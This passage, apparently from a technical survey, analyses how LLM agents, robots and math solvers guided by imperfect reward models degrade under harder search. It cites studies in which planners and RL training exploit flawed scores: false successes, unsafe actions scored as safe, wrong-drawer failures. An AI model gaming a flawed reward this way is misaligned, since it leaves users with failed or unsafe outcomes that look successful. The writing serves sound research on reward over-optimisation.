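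An untrained Llama 3 8B agent averaged 52.7 across nine tasks with greedy choice. Choosing the best of five runs with the explicit reward model raised the average to 61.5. The implicit model reached 54.7, and the prompted judge reached 52.1, slightly worse than greedy choice. Beam search with the explicit model, keeping five of 25 traces at each step, had the highest average at 63.3. But it did worse than best-of-5 on four of the nine tasks, and best-of-5 did worse than greedy choice on the PDDL puzzles.

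The explicit model relied mostly on the agent's actions. Removing the environment's responses from its input lowered the average by only 0.3 points, though the ScienceWorld result fell by 6.7 points. A reward model like this might miss the unexpected result of an action that looks right, such as a payment page that adds a fee.

Xia and colleagues also compared the two routes directly. They trained either the agent or a reward model on one kind of task, then tested the agent on all three kinds. The table shows the change in score, with the reward model choosing among five runs.

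| Trained on | What they trained | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Agent | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| WebShop | Reward model | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | Agent | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| ALFWorld | Reward model | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Agent | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| ScienceWorld | Reward model | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

Training the agent gave larger gains on the same task in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld but badly damaged its performance elsewhere. Xia and colleagues suggest that the trained agent overfits to action sequences from training and suppresses others that would also work. They support this with a test in ALFWorld, where they changed "clean X with Y" to "clean X using Y" and reworded heating and cooling in the same way. The success rate of AgentGym, an agent trained on such tasks, fell from 62% to 29%, while the untrained agent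 guided by the reward model stayed at 54.5%.

The two routes also work together. An agent trained on all three kinds of task scored 71.6 in ALFWorld by itself and 94.8 when the explicit reward model chose among five of its runs.

The reward model learned from an 8-billion-parameter agent's runs, but it helped a larger agent even more. It raised Llama 3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.9, while the smallest agent tested, with 1 billion parameters, gained 2.9 points. Qwen2.5 14B improved by 7.2 points overall, but its score on one set of software tools fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

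Larger gains for stronger agents seem to contradict the pattern that Chen and colleagues report. Part of the explanation may be that the possible gain from selection depends on how often the agent already succeeds. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, perfect selection among five independent runs raises its success rate by 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − *p*. That is 18 percentage points for *p* = 0.05, 53 for *p* = 0.3 and 10 for *p* = 0.9. Selection helps only when the runs include both successes and failures, which is less likely for very weak or very strong agents.

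Both studies measured their gains at modest search budgets, so the gains may not continue at larger ones. Xia and colleagues used five runs, or 25 candidate actions per step, for these results. Chen and colleagues explored at most ten runs per task, or 100 in the Game of 24.

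## What happens when the planner searches harder

A planner searches harder when it considers more candidates or puts more weight on the highest scores. A larger best-of-N pool would never hurt if the score were perfect, but when it is imperfect, success often rises at first and then falls as the planner over-optimises the score.

### One overrated run in a hundred

Suppose 30% of an agent's booking runs are valid, 69% obviously fail, and 1% are false successes, such as a non-refundable ticket with a flawless confirmation page. The reward model scores every valid run above every obvious failure, but it scores the false successes highest.

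Best-of-N then picks a valid run only if the pool contains at least one valid run and no false successes. The chance that none of the N runs is a false success is 0.99ᴺ. This includes the cases in which every run plainly fails, which have a chance of 0.69ᴺ, so

*P*(valid choice) = 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

| Runs (N) | Pool contains a valid run | Planner picks a valid run | Planner picks a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
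| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 66% | 64% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 10% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 74% | 26% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 5% | 95% |

Success peaks at N = 10 runs. At that size, the pool almost always contains a valid run, so extra runs mainly add chances of a false success. At about 120 runs, the planner does no better than picking at random.

A test on held-out pairs would hardly reveal the problem. False successes are one in 70 of the invalid runs, so the reward model orders 98.6% of valid–invalid pairs correctly. Another reward model could have the same accuracy but score one valid run in 70 below every failure. With that model, the planner would pick a valid run 97% of the time at N = 10 and nearly always at N = 100, because one of the other valid runs among the N candidates is enough.

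If false successes were ten times rarer, the pair accuracy would rise to 99.9% and the peak success rate to 98%. Success would still fall to 37%, but at N = 1,000 instead of N = 100.

The success rate falls because false successes outscore the valid runs. If both kinds of run had the same range of scores, it would level off at 30/31, or about 97%.

### Measuring search strength

N describes search strength only for best-of-N. A more general measure is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, which compares how likely the planner and the unaided agent are to produce each trace:

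KL = average of log[*P*_planner(*h*) / *P*_agent(*h*)], taken over the traces *h* that the planner chooses.

It is 0 if the planner leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, and it grows as the planner favours traces that the agent rarely produces.

For best-of-N, the value doesn't depend on what the reward model has learned. Rank all the runs that the agent could produce by score, and let *u* be a run's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single run is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of N runs lands at *u* with density N*u*ᴺ⁻¹. That density is the ratio in the definition, and the average of log *u* for the best run is −1/N, so

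KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Each further doubling of N adds only about 0.7.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL, which is not always its exact value. The formula is accurate when the agent is unlikely to produce the same output twice. If there are only two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. The formula should therefore work well for long agent runs, which rarely repeat exactly, but it could overstate the search strength of a planner that chooses among a few possible clicks.

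### Rise and fall in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled pairs of LLM answers with its scores and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a small model and measured the answers' true quality with the large one.

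True quality rose and then fell. With *d* = √KL, the gain from best-of-N followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using a larger LLM to write the answers reduced the gain from selection but hardly changed the KL at which quality peaked.

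Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but it needed much more KL for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare optimisation methods.

These experiments used LLMs from the GPT-3 generation, so their exact numbers are mainly of historical interest. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for standard best-of-N.

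Random errors alone need not make quality fall. If a score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a higher score always means a higher expected quality. The expected quality just rises more slowly than the score, by the fraction

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow at extreme scores. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were better may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

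*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. As the planner searches harder, the paper says, true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Its theorem allows at most one turning point for best-of-N. That is correct if true quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, as in the booking example. But if the top 0.1% of scores belonged to valid runs again, success would start to recover at a very large N.

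### How much search the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. They proved, for a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, that

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, stronger search can't raise the limit.

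With 1,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, the logarithm is 3.0, which corresponds to best-of-56. With 100,000 comparisons and the same *p*, it is 7.6, which corresponds to best-of-N with N above 5,000. A hundred times as much data therefore supports much more search, but it raises the limit on the gain by only 58%.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, again using a larger reward model as the ground truth. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √log *M*, as predicted. A formula with log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both imply strongly diminishing returns. The theory leaves out systematic labelling errors, which more data doesn't correct.

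### Choosing among more agent runs

Tests on coding agents have mostly used too few runs to show a clear fall in success. *SWE-World* (2026) had three trained reward models choose among up to eight runs on SWE-bench Verified. One raised success steadily from 55.0% with a single run to 68.2% with eight. Another stopped improving at about five runs, and the third fluctuated after three. Both ended below 60%.

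*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on a wider range of tasks, including finance, robotics and office tasks. The judges marked each run pass or fail, and the planner picked at random among the passes. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time.

| Judge | Success with ten runs | Number of runs with the highest success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3% | 9 |
| Majority vote of three LLMs | 31.3% | 5 |
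| Agent that inspects the files | 33.9% | 5 |
| Same agent with a refined checking procedure | 45.5% | 10 |

GPT-5.2 gave no benefit because only 21.6% of the runs it approved had succeeded, slightly below the success rate across all runs. Refining the inspecting agent's written procedure cut its false approvals from 105 to 71 on the 203 test runs.

Two of the judges did worse when choosing from ten runs than from five, but this is weak evidence of over-optimisation. A random choice among approved runs doesn't favour the most overrated one, so success should level off as the pool grows. Each result also comes from only 112 selections (14 tasks, eight times each), with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the drop after five runs could be chance.

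### Robots planning with a learned score

Bakshi and Bose's *Goodhart in the Planner* provides much stronger evidence from simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Bakshi and Bose used the averaging planner from the previous section, which searches among noisy variations of what a trained starting agent would do next.

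The planner tested each variation in the true simulator, so it never mispredicted the physics. As a control, the researchers ran it with the true reward in place of the learned score. If both versions got worse under harder search, the planning method would be at least part of the cause.

The tasks included two simulated walkers, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper, and a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. The training labels came from three sources:

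- For each walker, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips. Their labels matched the true ranking on 73% of the cheetah pairs and 64% of the hopper pairs.
- For each arm task, a program with deliberate random errors labelled 2,000 pairs and matched the true ranking on 86–88% of them. Some reward models used only the first 500.
- The two researchers also labelled drawer and plate pairs themselves, without seeing the true rewards. On one set of 300 drawer pairs, the labeller matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided and marked the other 18% as too close to call.

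The table shows the average true reward. Gentle search used a temperature of 3. Hard search used a temperature of 0.01, which puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring variations.

| Task and labels | Starting agent | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from the program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
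| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from the program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search lowered the true reward in every row. For the cheetah, it fell from 480 to 262, whereas it rose from 884 to 980 when the planner used the true reward itself. The most accurate labels gave the worst result. With the 300 human labels, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search and in none of 20 under hard search. The starting agent had opened it in 10 of 10.

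The hopper result is less clear, because harder search also lowered its reward from 575 to 396 when the planner used the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and the hopper often fell over later in the run. The planning method therefore caused some of the hopper's drop in reward.

Harder search doesn't always hurt performance. In the window task, the arm earned 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search, whatever the number of labels. Random variations harmed the starting agent's plans less there than in the other tasks, and choosing plans by the learned score more than made up for that harm.

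With more labels, hard search no longer lowered the drawer reward, but it still lowered the plate reward. With 2,000 labels from the program, going from gentle to hard search raised the drawer reward from 899 to 948 and lowered the plate reward from 977 to 319.

Searching harder also hurt best-of-N when the reward model was trained on few pairs. Bakshi and Bose had a reward model choose among N noisy copies of the starting agent's next action. A single noisy action earned 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate, but best-of-16 earned only 530 and 375 with a reward model trained on 500 pairs. With a reward model trained on 2,000 pairs, best-of-N beat the single noisy action at every N.

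The tasks are simulated, the reward models are small, and most of the results rest on 10 or 20 runs. The human labels came from the two researchers and covered only two tasks. The effect still appeared in two further checks. One replaced the simulator with a learned model of the physics for the cheetah and drawer tasks. The other used a reward model that judged the drawer task from camera images, and hard search opened the drawer in just 1 of 10 runs.

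### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on 500 drawer labels ordered 88% of its held-out pairs correctly. On the planner's own proposals, however, the correlation between its scores and the true rewards was only 0.07. If both are normally distributed, a correlation of ρ means that the model orders a share

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

of pairs correctly. For ρ = 0.07, that is 52%, barely better than guessing.

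The likely reason is that the two tests involve different comparisons. The labelled clips came from runs with added noise ranging from none to a great deal, so in many pairs one clip was clearly better. The planner's proposals are 256 variations of one plan from one starting point. A reward model can easily rank reaching for the drawer above flailing, yet be unable to predict which of two similar reaches will catch the handle.

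The reverse happened with the hopper, whose reward model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward on single steps in the labelled data, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

Bakshi and Bose show why the correlation on proposals matters. For a small amount of search, the expected gain in true reward over choosing at random among the proposals is approximately

√2 · ρ · σ · *d*,

where σ is the spread of the proposals' true rewards and *d* is √KL, as before. A reward model with a correlation near 0 therefore adds almost nothing from the start, whatever its held-out accuracy. The measured slopes were within 6% of this prediction in 11 of 13 settings.

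As the search gets stronger, the true reward stops rising when the correlation among the proposals that the planner now favours reaches 0. For the walkers, this happened at a *d* of about 1.0 to 1.2 (best-of-10 has a *d* of 1.2). On the drawer and the plate with 500 labels, even the weakest search lowered the true reward.

### The pairs that people could not separate

The human drawer labels seem to have failed because of the pairs that the labeller couldn't separate. Of the 300 pairs, 55 were too close to call. Bakshi and Bose retrained the reward model on different versions of the same pairs to find out what was missing:

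| Training pairs | Hard search opened the drawer |
|---|---|
| All 300, in their true order | 6 of 10 runs |
| 245, after dropping 55 at random | 6 of 10 runs |
| 245, after dropping the 55 close pairs | 0 of 10 runs |

All three versions used the true ranking, so labelling mistakes can't explain the difference. The number of pairs can't explain it either. The close pairs contained information that the others didn't. They probably resembled the choices the planner faces, since its proposals are also close variations.

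The earlier advice about ties assumed that the traces differ only in something irrelevant. But a person may also mark two robot clips as a tie because the difference is too small to see. That label doesn't help the reward model learn the difference, which may determine whether the drawer opens.

Leaving out close pairs also makes a reward model look more accurate. The model trained on the human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but the planner opened the drawer least often when using it.

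### Two patterns of failure

Bakshi and Bose also compared the true reward with the learned score of the actions that the robot finally carried out. Two patterns emerged.

On the drawer task with the program's labels, the learned score rose sharply while the true reward fell. In one recorded run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner that the training data did not cover and stayed there because the reward model gave that position a high score.

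The learned score fell along with the true reward with the human labels and on the plate task. The planner chose plans with high predicted scores, but after it carried out the first action and planned again, it didn't achieve those scores. In one run, the arm made a pulling motion about 10 cm in front of the drawer handle. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates tends to produce this kind of shortfall, even if the reward model isn't biased towards any particular position.

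The researchers offer these explanations as interpretations of the results and have not proven them. If the explanations are right, a developer watching the learned score during a run would see a warning in the second case, but in the first case the run would appear to be going well.

Unfamiliar situations alone were not enough to cause failure. On the window task, most situations the arm reached were outside the labelled data even without search, but searching with the learned score still helped.

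### Unsafe actions that look safe

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced the scoring errors themselves, which makes the errors' effect easier to trace. A robot model proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a simulator scored each one for progress and safety. The researchers either added noise to this simulator's predicted object positions or made its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The robot acted in an accurate simulator, so the errors affected only which sequence was chosen.

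Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 still helped slightly. The share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% under accurate scoring. The share with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% under accurate scoring.

Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, where the arm in the scoring simulator responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out such groups because their results got worse, and each percentage comes from 50 runs.

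Khattar and colleagues then looked at what kind of unsafe action the planner chose. Sometimes the simulator predicts a violation, but the progress score outweighs it. A planner can prevent this by rejecting every action with a predicted violation. At other times the simulator wrongly predicts no violation, so the same rule would not reject the action.

To isolate these missed violations, the researchers applied the rejection rule to saved decisions with noisy object positions. The planner chose 95 unsafe actions when each pool had five candidates and 161 when each had 75. As in the booking example, the larger pools contained more bad candidates that looked excellent.

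### When success and failure rise together

Optimising a flawed score can increase valid and invalid behaviour at the same time. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack* when they trained a simulated robot with reinforcement learning. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Opening the upper drawer further, without opening the middle one, counted as a wrong-drawer failure.

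Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

| Source of the reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working. The same agents behaved similarly on a real robot arm. Over 120 trials, those trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the untrained agent and 10% for those trained on task completion.

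Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem either. Its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but 0.539, close to chance, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind, and wrong-drawer runs made up only about 17% of the failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily distinguished these runs from successes.

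To explain the rise in both outcomes, Luo and colleagues start from the same formula that underlies DPO, in which optimisation multiplies each run's probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results. When the optimisation is weak (β is large), the share of any kind of run is multiplied by approximately

1 + (its average score − the average score of all runs)/β.

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 across all runs. With β = 10, the share of successes would therefore grow by 3.2% and the share of wrong-drawer failures by 2.9%. A failure becomes more common if it scores above the average of the runs it can replace, even if it scores lower than success.

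The researchers used this rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while ignoring a similar cube nearby. The untrained agent chose between the cubes by their position, so it sometimes stacked the wrong one. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, as predicted. In two other arrangements, the rule predicted no increase, and training eliminated wrong stacks.

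A further experiment linked the failures to the credit Robometer gave for moving the wrong object. After each run, the researchers returned the objects not named in the instruction to their original places, re-rendered the images, and scored them with Robometer. Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points but raised wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

Robometer scores and success can rise together at first, but stronger optimisation can eventually make success fall. In another set of drawer experiments, the agent could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random input, which let one training method concentrate on the patterns with the highest Robometer scores. Wrong-drawer failures then replaced successes, and the success rate fell in both training runs.

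## Why step-by-step search can discard good plans

Beam search scores unfinished plans at every step to decide which to continue, while best-of-N uses its score only once per task, to choose among finished runs. Because beam search never returns to a plan it has dropped, it can discard one that would have ended well.

Dropping plans early helps when the score is reliable. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right half the time, and no mistake can be repaired. A complete run succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so best-of-4 succeeds at most 0.4% of the time. A planner that proposes four actions at each step, and always picks a correct one when there is one, gets through each step 94% of the time and through the whole task 52% of the time. Both planners propose 40 actions. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds a theoretical advantage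 of beam search over best-of-N.

### How small risks compound

Now suppose the score is imperfect, and the planner has a 98% chance at each step of keeping at least one plan that can still succeed. The chance that it still has such a plan after *T* steps is 0.98ᵀ, which is 55% after 30 steps and 13% after 100. To have a 90% chance after 30 steps, it would need a 99.65% chance at each step. For 100 steps, it would need 99.9%.

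*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses where this risk comes from in LLMs that solve mathematics problems step by step. The beginning of a solution is **viable** if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer, and non-viable otherwise. Its score is its true value plus two errors: a bias of limited size, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each beginning.

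The simplest planner keeps only the beginning with the highest score. Suppose it has *n*₊ viable and *n*₋ non-viable beginnings to choose from. Joo and Klabjan proved that the chance of a non-viable one scoring highest is at least

Φ(λ/σ)^*n*₊ · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^*n*₋].

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *z*. Γ is the largest lead in score that any viable beginning has over any non-viable one before noise. λ sets a cutoff, measured from the best noise-free score of a viable beginning. The first factor is the chance that every viable beginning scores below the cutoff after noise is added, and the second is the chance that at least one non-viable beginning scores above it. If both happen, the planner picks a non-viable beginning. The bound holds for every λ and is most informative at the λ that makes it largest.

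The table applies the formula to eight beginnings with Γ equal to σ. The last column gives the exact chance if every viable beginning leads every non-viable one by exactly Γ.

| Viable beginnings | Lower bound on a wrong choice | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 6% | 16% |
| 1 of 8 | 35% | 61% |

The noise is the same in both rows, but it does much more harm when the agent is weak. A weak agent proposes fewer viable beginnings that could score high, and more non-viable ones that could score high by luck. A reward model therefore has the most trouble compensating for an agent's weakness when the agent is weakest.

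Proposing more actions has the same two effects as enlarging a best-of-N pool. The proposals are more likely to include a viable beginning, but they also include more non-viable ones that could score highest because of noise.

A wider beam helps because a planner that keeps *w* beginnings loses the last viable one only when at least *w* non-viable ones outscore it. In the second row of the table, keeping two beginnings instead of one lowers the risk from 61% to 41%, and keeping four lowers it to 18%. The remaining risk recurs at every step, and Joo and Klabjan show that it compounds as in the 98% example.

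### Doubts about the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that the noise is independent. A reward model that overrates one plan for ending in a confirmation page will overrate similar plans too. Joo and Klabjan say their noise model isn't meant to cover all errors, and they treat shared errors separately. They chose normal noise because it makes the mathematics manageable.

The definition of viability is also too broad if taken literally. An LLM can write "that was wrong, let me start again" after almost any beginning, so almost every beginning has some continuation that reaches the right answer. In practice, the useful measure is how likely the agent is to write such a continuation.

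The paper's abstract suggests that non-viable beginnings become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. The theorems show only that the total risk accumulates, and they assume that the noise never grows from one step to the next, because the outcome becomes easier to predict near the end. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) provides some support for this assumption. It found that the correlation between a process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. A planner that prunes from the first step therefore uses its least reliable scores to decide which beginnings to discard.

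### When independent attempts overtake guided search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent attempts. They tested two LLMs, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). One kind of reward model predicted whether an unfinished solution would end correctly, and another predicted whether each step was correct. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

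On GSM8K, search guided by step-correctness scores led independent attempts by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution per problem. Independent attempts had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and they were about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, independent attempts overtook search guided by outcome predictions at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

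The gap was wider on harder problems. The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of independent attempts, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH, where Level 5 is the hardest. For the last column, the researchers left Level 5 problems out of the training data.

| Score and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome prediction, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
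| Outcome prediction, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Step correctness, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step correctness, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

These comparisons favor guided search, which proposed eight candidates at each step for every solution it finished and so generated far more text than the same number of independent attempts. Some of its early lead may come from this extra computation.

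To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the LLM complete each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if any completion was correct. In 77–89% of failed searches guided by outcome predictions, the LLM had proposed viable partial solutions at some step, but the planner had discarded them all. The test can miss partial solutions that the LLM rarely completes correctly. With 16 completions, for example, it misses 44% of those with a 5% chance of success.

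A user receives only one of the 32 solutions, so high coverage helps only if a correct one is chosen. Independent attempts leave more of that choice to the reward model. Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer rather than coverage, using a 7-billion-parameter LLM on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping four | 71.9% |
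| Keeping only the best of six at each step | 71.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| Perfect choice among eight solutions | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated considerably more text without performing better. Best-first search always extends the unfinished solution with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree, so it depends heavily on unreliable early scores. This version of Monte Carlo tree search avoids these early scores by scoring only finished solutions.

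Step-by-step search can still be the better choice when the number of samples is small. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends beam search for hard questions with few samples, but tree search only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate.

### Agents that can recover

All of these results concern mathematical reasoning, in which the LLM writes a solution without any response from outside. An agent on a booking site, however, sees a new page after each action. If it clicks on the wrong fare, the next page may show "non-refundable", which gives both the agent and the reward model new information. The agent can also press the back button, so a plan can remain viable after a wrong click.

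Losing the last good plan does less harm if the agent can recover later. Suppose the planner again loses its last good plan 2% of the time at each step, but an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track 20% of the time at each later step. The chance of being on track then levels off at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%, however long the run. Recovery doesn't reduce the risk from actions that the agent can't undo, such as a payment, or from mistakes that the environment doesn't reveal, such as overlooking a refund rule that the customer discovers only on cancelling.

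Widening the beam can also lower an agent's success rate outside mathematics. Xi and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop using beam search, keeping two, four or eight unfinished runs and trying the same number of actions from each. As the beam widened, the success rate fell from 19.5% to 18.5% and then 8.0% with an outcome-trained reward model, but rose from 30.5% to 51.5% and then 62.5% with their own step scores. The fall largely disappeared with a 3-billion-parameter agent, which scored 51%, 59% and 57% with the outcome-trained model.

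The same researchers ran the larger agent with both beam search and best-of-N, using their step scores for each. In WebShop, where runs last at most six rounds, beam search with eight kept runs scored 76.0 and best-of-64 scored 74.0. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where runs last up to 20 rounds, beam search scored 89.8, below both best-of-64 (94.4) and best-of-8 (91.4). Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but two environments with about 100 test tasks each aren't enough to show that run length is the cause.

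### Keeping plans that differ

If a reward model overrates a whole group of similar plans, those plans can fill the beam and push out everything else. One defence, described in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), is to run an independent beam search in each of several subtrees, so plans in one subtree can't displace those in another.

Joo and Klabjan's **maximin** rule instead changes how the planner fills a single beam. From all the candidates, it keeps the set of *m* plans with the highest value of

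Σᵢ *s*ᵢ − *B* · √(Σᵢ Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ).

Both sums run over the kept plans. *s*ᵢ is a plan's score, and *K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two plans, computed from the reward model's internal representations of them. It ranges from nearly 0 for very different plans to 1 for identical ones. *B* reflects how wrong the scores might be, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary beam search.

Suppose a planner can keep only two of three booking plans. The first two plans look for the cheapest fare by almost the same route, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78 and a similarity of 0.95. The third opens the fare rules first, scores 0.70, and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two. With *B* = 0.5, the maximin rule gives that pair a value of 1.58 − 0.5 × √3.9 = 0.59, and gives the first and third plans a value of 1.50 − 0.5 × √2.2 = 0.76. It therefore keeps the third plan instead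 of the second.

If similar plans have similar scoring errors, the penalty is the largest amount by which the kept plans' total score can exceed their total true value. The rule then maximises the lowest total value consistent with the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the kept plans is viable.

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small LLMs on four sets of math problems, with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. These are the accuracies on 500 problems from MATH.

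| LLM and budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The reported average improvement over ordinary beam search is 17–35% in relative terms, but the published accuracies give a lower range, from about 3% to 28% depending on the LLM and the budget. The largest gains come from two sets of only 30 problems each from the AIME competition. In one case, solving five problems instead of fewer than three counts as an 88% improvement. The average gain across all 16 comparisons is modest, at about 2 percentage points, but the rule added only 0.27% to the running time at the smaller budget and never did worse than best-of-N.

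The maximin rule's accuracy depends on how *B* is chosen. On a sample of 100 problems, the rule solved 79% when *B* was estimated from how much the scores varied within each solution, but between 71% and 78% when *B* was fixed. Ordinary beam search solved 76%.

The similarity measure may be a weakness for agents. Two plans that differ only in selecting the $362 or the $391 fare look almost identical, so the rule could treat them as duplicates and keep only the wrong one. The rule is most likely to remove some of these near-copies, which also make good hard negatives in training.

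Yu and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which the planner picks plans at random, with higher-scoring plans more likely to be picked. This raised the share of selections that kept a viable beginning by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, with the largest gains on problems unlike the training data. They did not report whether complete searches then solved more problems.

### Search that can go back

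A planner that can undo steps doesn't have to get every choice right the first time. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show why this helps when the score is always one step late. The planner can't use such a score to choose its current action, but it can use it to check whether the previous one was a mistake. On a booking site, the score might drop only after the agent has selected the $362 fare and the next page has loaded. A planner that only moves forward can't then go back and choose another fare.

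Their method, VGB, moves at random through the tree of possible plans. Half the time it stays where it is, a technical device that the proof needs. Otherwise it either deletes the last step or adds a new one, with chances in proportion to these weights:

- The weight for deleting the last step is the score of the current beginning.
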